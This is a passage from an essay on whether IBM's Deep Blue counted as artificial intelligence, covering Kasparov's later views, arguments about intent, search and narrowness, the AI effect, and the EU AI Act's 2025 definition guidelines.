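Two weeks after the match, Kasparov was still full of admiration for the machine. In *IBM OWES MANKIND A REMATCH*, he credited it with "a very human sense of danger" in game 2 and thought the moment might deserve a Nobel Prize. He called the game an enigma he had never solved and asked IBM to disclose how the machine had done it. He challenged IBM to ten more games under an independent organizer, with advance access to the logs of ten Deep Blue games. IBM declined and retired the machine.

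By 2010 Kasparov had come close to Hsu's position. In an essay for the New York Review of Books, he wrote that Deep Blue was "only intelligent the way your programmable alarm clock is intelligent" (Kasparov, 2010). He called the victory a human achievement by the IBM team. AI researchers, he wrote, were pleased with the result but dismayed that the machine had won by crunching numbers, not with the human creativity and intuition their predecessors had imagined. He repeated the alarm clock comparison in MIT Technology Review's *I Was There When* (2022) and admitted that he had been caught up in the hype.

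Kasparov withdrew the accusation in *Deep Thinking*. He wrote that he had always answered "I don't know" when asked whether Deep Blue cheated, but that after twenty years of reflection and analysis his answer was "no". Schaeffer (2017), in *Kasparov Thinks Deeply about His Battle with a Machine*, quotes the passage and adds that Kasparov apologizes in several places for his behavior. Kasparov remained angry that IBM had refused a rematch, and called science the real victim.

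Kasparov still had some doubts after the withdrawal. He told Doggers in the same interview that he had made his peace with IBM, but that the company had never properly explained the bishop move. He said he had asked to see the line in which winning the pawns became dangerous, and that nobody had shown it to him. When Doggers mentioned Hsu's explanation for the missed draw, Kasparov replied that "somehow all these bugs work in their favor". Doggers pointed out that this bug had nearly lost Deep Blue the game.

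*Kasparov on machine intelligence* (Friedel, August 2026) contains excerpts from an interview Kasparov gave to the Washington Post. Friedel had been on Kasparov's team in 1997, but the excerpts do not mention the accusation. In them, Kasparov discusses AI in general and says that "Brute computing force is ruling the world of AI." In 2010, he had said that Deep Blue's reliance on brute force disappointed people who had hoped for artificial intelligence.

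## Whether the denial holds, and the AI effect

Whether Hsu was right depends partly on what "artificial intelligence" means, and people who argued about Deep Blue used the term in three ways. Some called a program AI if it worked by methods that AI researchers had developed, and Deep Blue was AI in this sense. Others meant the imitation of human thought, as IBM's website apparently did, and Deep Blue did not choose its moves as people do. The term can also mean the ability to handle many kinds of task, and Deep Blue could handle only one.

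When Hsu denied in 2005 that Deep Blue was artificial intelligence, he did not define the term. His reasons were that the builders had not aimed at AI and that the machine could only play chess. Many commentators added a third reason, that searching blindly through millions of positions is not thinking.

### The builders' intent

The argument from intent assumes that the builders only wanted to beat the world champion, and that a machine is artificial intelligence only if its makers meant it to be.

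The assumption about the builders is largely true. Murray Campbell told Scientific American that he was working on AI more generally at Carnegie Mellon, and that the chess machine was a side project. But Hsu did present the work to AI researchers, as a contributor to a panel at the 1991 International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence. *The Current and Future Role of Chess in Artificial Intelligence* (Levinson, Hsu and colleagues, 1991) is the write-up of that panel in the proceedings. Hsu argued that a chess machine should not rely too much on human experts. Strong players had repeatedly revised Deep Thought's evaluation function without improving it much, and had sometimes made it worse. He suggested that people tell the program which features of a position mattered and use statistical procedures to work out, from databases of good games, how much each should count. Learning from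 examples is a standard AI technique, so Hsu was willing to borrow from the field even though his goal was a stronger chess machine.

The assumption about what makes something AI is much weaker. People often make things they did not set out to make. If engineers built a machine that could hold a conversation and learn any trade, few people would deny that it was artificial intelligence just because the engineers had only wanted to win a prize.

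Intent matters more to what kind of research the project was. A month after the match, John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, reviewed a book on computer chess. In the review, *AI as Sport* (1997), he called Deep Blue's win the culmination of a long engineering effort and a major sporting event, and he meant this as a criticism. Researchers had long called chess the *Drosophila* of AI, after the fruit fly that geneticists breed to study heredity. HiLobrow's *Chess Match (11)* (2010) quotes McCarthy's complaint that computer chess had developed as if geneticists had "organized fruit fly races" and bred flies to win them. McCarthy and Hsu therefore agreed that the project was engineering, but this does not settle whether the machine was AI.

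### Blind search

The argument from method is that Deep Blue searched through positions without understanding them, and that a machine that does not understand what it is doing is not thinking. Hsu came close to this view when he told Spicer that a large search may look intelligent even though the machine works "very stupidly".

Korf replied that search is one of the oldest techniques in AI. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern had described minimax in 1944. In the 1950s, AI researchers added alpha-beta pruning and the scoring of positions with a heuristic, or rule of thumb. They developed this kind of search largely for problems such as chess, and it was the core of Deep Blue. Chess was also prominent in the earliest books on AI, alongside Arthur Samuel's checkers program. Korf concluded that "if any technique deserves to be called AI, this one does."

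This is a strong case that Deep Blue belonged to the field of AI research. It does not show that the machine was thinking, because researchers in that field could have invented a useful technique that has little to do with thought.

The AI researcher Drew McDermott argued in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (1997) that any real explanation of intelligence must break it down into steps that are not themselves intelligent, because intelligent steps would still need explaining. The brain presumably works this way too, since no single operation of a neuron shows any intelligence. If being made of unintelligent steps were enough to prove that a machine was not thinking, it would also prove that people do not think.

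McDermott also doubted that people know how they think. He imagined a grandmaster whose skill came mostly from comparing the position on the board with 10,000 others he had studied. The right comparison would simply occur to him, and observers would call it insight. If a computer made the same comparisons, observers would see it check each position in turn and call the process blind. McDermott thought grandmasters probably did not search as Deep Blue did, but he expected their method to look just as mechanical in a program.

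His argument refutes the claim that a blind process can never be intelligent. It does not show that Deep Blue's process was intelligent, because a pocket calculator also consists of unintelligent steps. After the 1996 match, the philosopher John Searle said in *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, a New York Times story carried by The Spokesman-Review, that a machine that beats people at chess is no more important than a calculator that beats them at arithmetic. Searle held that human intelligence requires consciousness, and asked whether the computer worried about its next move. By this standard, no unconscious machine could have human intelligence, whatever its method, so Searle's objection was not specific to brute force.

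Herbert Simon, whose 1957 prediction had proved too optimistic, took the opposite view in the same story. He admitted he had not expected brute force to succeed, but said, "I would call what Deep Blue does thinking," because the machine combined brute force with a sophisticated evaluation function and some ability to discard useless moves. Simon thought people did the same in different proportions. He may have made Deep Blue sound more selective than it was, but its search extensions and evaluation function support his general point.

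The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, also quoted in that story, said that a machine can bypass deep thinking in chess "the way you can fly without flapping your wings". A year later, McDermott used the same comparison to reach the opposite conclusion, writing that denying that Deep Blue thinks about chess is like denying that an airplane flies because it does not flap its wings. Hofstadter used flying to stand for playing chess and flapping for thinking, while McDermott used flying to stand for thinking and flapping for the human way of doing it. The comparison cannot settle the argument because each man had already decided what thinking was.

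The mathematician Alan Turing considered McDermott's possibility in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), where he suggested that machines might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what people do. On that view, the fact that Deep Blue played unlike Kasparov does not prove that it did not think.

### A machine that could only play chess

Hsu's other reason was that Deep Blue could do only one thing. He assumed that intelligence requires an ability to deal with many different situations, which Deep Blue did not have. His example of the machine computing on through the September 11 attacks illustrates this, since Deep Blue could not detect a disaster around it or do anything about one.

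McDermott rejected the argument from method but accepted the argument from narrowness. He wrote that Deep Blue was unintelligent "because it is so narrow". It could not recognize or pick up a chess piece, or talk about a game it had just won. By the end of his article he had softened his view and called the machine a "little bit" intelligent, because it knew a great deal about a very small subject. This is close to Hsu's concession that one could call Deep Blue intelligent in a limited domain.

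The AI researchers Ken Ford and Pat Hayes thought narrowness was no objection. In *What's Wrong With HAL?* (1997), they asked readers to imagine a dog that was the second-best chess player in the world. Everyone would agree that the dog was very smart, even if it could not hold a conversation or fully understand what a chess match was. They also pointed out that nobody criticizes a cheese grater for being bad at making omelettes. They argued that people criticize a chess program for being narrow because they see it as a step toward a machine that thinks like a human.

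The dog is a less convincing counterexample than it appears, because a real dog can also find food, recognize its owner and run away from a fire. If it learned chess as well, people might call it smart because it had mastered something so far from what dogs normally do. Deep Blue could only play chess, which its engineers had designed it to do. But the example shows that people accept a single remarkable ability as evidence of intelligence without first requiring the ability to hold a conversation.

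Ford and Hayes described Deep Blue as a tool, much as Hsu did. They thought the match could be seen as a contest between the champion and a person who used Deep Blue to choose his moves, and they found it remarkable that someone who knew so little chess could do so well. Unlike Hsu, they saw no conflict between calling the machine a tool and calling it intelligent. They thought the goal of AI was to build tools that extend human intelligence, as a steam shovel extends human muscle.

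Shortly before the rematch, UC Santa Cruz's *Deep Blue Inspires Deep Thinking About Artificial Intelligence By Computer Scientist* reported that Robert Levinson, an AI researcher at the university, considered Deep Blue a wonderful piece of engineering but "a long way from artificial intelligence". He placed it somewhere on the scale of intelligence but said it lacked autonomy and adaptability. With his student Jeff Wilkinson, he argued that a program should be able to assess its own errors, generalize from experience and improve without help from its designers. Deep Blue did little of this, and when it played badly, Benjamin and the engineers had to find and correct the fault.

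Levinson had built a program called Morph that came closer to his own standard. It started with little more than the legal moves and learned from whether it won or lost. Early versions occasionally beat novice tournament players, but then the program stopped improving. Deep Blue was far stronger, which made it easy for researchers to neglect programs like Morph. Levinson had said at the 1991 panel that brute-force search had been "so successful that little else has been tried".

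Jonathan Schaeffer, a computer scientist who worked on chess programs, made a similar complaint at the panel. He said that most work on computer chess was "engineering, not science", and gave special-purpose chips, Hsu's specialty, as an example. He also predicted that conventional methods would be unable to beat the world champion for a long time. Deep Blue proved the prediction wrong six years later, but the win did not answer his question about what researchers had learned from the work on speed.

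Deep Blue's narrowness is a good reason to deny that it had anything like human intelligence, but not to exclude it from the field of AI, because most of what the field had produced was narrow too. Samuel's program only played checkers, and speech-recognition systems only recognized speech.

### The AI effect

Some AI researchers suspect that denials like Hsu's have more to do with the AI effect than with the machines. The AI effect is people's habit of no longer treating a task as a test of intelligence once a machine can do it.

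The computer scientist Larry Tesler gave an early version of the idea in about 1970, which became known as Tesler's Theorem. People usually quote it as "Artificial Intelligence is whatever hasn't been done yet". In *CV*, a page on his website, Tesler said his actual words were "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". He was talking about people who think intelligence makes humans unique, and who therefore decide that anything a machine or an animal can do must be something else. The popular version, by contrast, is about which problems count as AI.

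Tan, the Deep Blue team's manager, said something closer to the popular version in his 1996 interview with Horgan: "Before you understand the problem, you call it AI." AI researchers usually complain about this pattern, but Tan offered it as a good reason for saying the chess project was not AI.

Korf thought the pattern was damaging his field. Researchers in areas like computer vision and speech understanding had founded their own conferences and journals, and many no longer considered themselves AI researchers. If every successful area left, AI would keep only its failures and its newest ideas, and its reputation would suffer. He saw IBM's denial as another case of this and wanted AI researchers to reclaim computer chess. In *Happy Deep Blue Day*, Davies (2006) also used Deep Blue as an example and repeated a joke among researchers that AI stands for "Almost Implemented".

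### Whether the AI effect explains Hsu

Hofstadter fits the AI effect well. *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, his 1979 book about minds and machines, treated chess as a creative activity like composing music. By 1996 he was saying that he "used to think chess required thought" but now realized it did not. He still put music and literature beyond the reach of machines. He knew about this pattern, because *Gödel, Escher, Bach* cites Tesler's Theorem. But he may have learned something about chess rather than made an excuse, because machines were playing it well without doing anything he recognized as thinking.

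Kasparov changed his standard too, between his 1989 remark about books and plays and his alarm clock comparison in 2010. After the 1996 match, the technology forecaster Paul Saffo openly asked, "what's the new arbitrary measure?" and suggested Go, or filling in a tax form without getting audited.

Other critics had settled on their objections before Deep Blue won. Searle had already published a book arguing against the possibility of mechanical thought. In an unfinished 1989 paper, McCarthy complained that chess programming had become more like a sport and a business than a science. The philosopher Tim van Gelder joked in *Into the Deep Blue Yonder* that humanity's "spin-doctors" had a face-saving interpretation ready before the match was over. If so, some of those who played down the result did not invent a new standard in response to it.

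The AI effect would explain Hsu's denial only if he had once thought that beating the champion required artificial intelligence, and then changed his mind after doing it. Nothing in his known statements suggests this. He told Spicer that the project started in 1985 from an interest in speed alone, but this is weak evidence by itself because he said it twenty years later, after the victory. However, the 1990 article he co-wrote had already taken the engineering view. Tan's denial also came before the 1997 victory, just after Kasparov had beaten the machine.

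A version of the AI effect may still have influenced Hsu indirectly. Tan told Horgan that people began treating chess as a problem of computation in the late 1970s and early 1980s, when they found that this worked better than AI techniques. By his account, chess stopped being an AI problem once researchers had found a promising method, more than ten years before a machine beat the champion. Hsu told Spicer about a similar change, and said of the discovery that faster machines played better, "that's when I got interested". He did not have to change his standard after the victory because others had already changed theirs before he joined the work.

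### The European Union's definition

Whether a chess program is artificial intelligence is now also a legal question. The European Union's AI Act applies only to systems that meet its definition of AI, which requires, among other things, that a system infer from its input "how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions. The European Commission published guidelines on this definition in February 2025 and adopted their final text on July 29.

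The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) use a chess program as an example in a section on systems outside the definition. The program uses minimax with a heuristic evaluation function and can assess positions "without requiring prior learning from data". The Commission does not mention Deep Blue, but Deep Blue had the same basic design. A May summary, Privacy World's *Understanding the Scope of Artificial Intelligence (AI) System Definition* (2025), already listed chess programs "based solely on minimax algorithms" among the exclusions.

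Elsewhere in the guidelines, however, the Commission counts "search and optimisation methods" as AI techniques, along with systems that reason from knowledge supplied by human experts. Deep Blue fits both descriptions. Its engineers also used some data to build it, since grandmasters' games helped them adjust the evaluation function. A lawyer could use the guidelines to argue either that Deep Blue was AI or that it was not.

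Critics noticed this kind of inconsistency at once. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) found no "obvious underlying logic" in the choice of examples, and the Irish Council for Civil Liberties titled its response *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025). The Commission says that the guidelines are not binding and that no list can be used to determine automatically whether a system qualifies. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

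The Commission's reasons for excluding some systems resemble Levinson's objections more than Hsu's, and do not depend on what the builders intended. The Commission says a system may fall outside the definition because it has a limited ability to analyze patterns and adjust its output autonomously, and that heuristic programs may adapt and generalize less well than systems that learn from experience. For software that improves mathematical optimization, it also suggests that many years of established use may be a sign that a system does only "basic data processing". A method could therefore stop counting as AI partly because people have used it for a long time, which comes close to making the AI effect a legal test.
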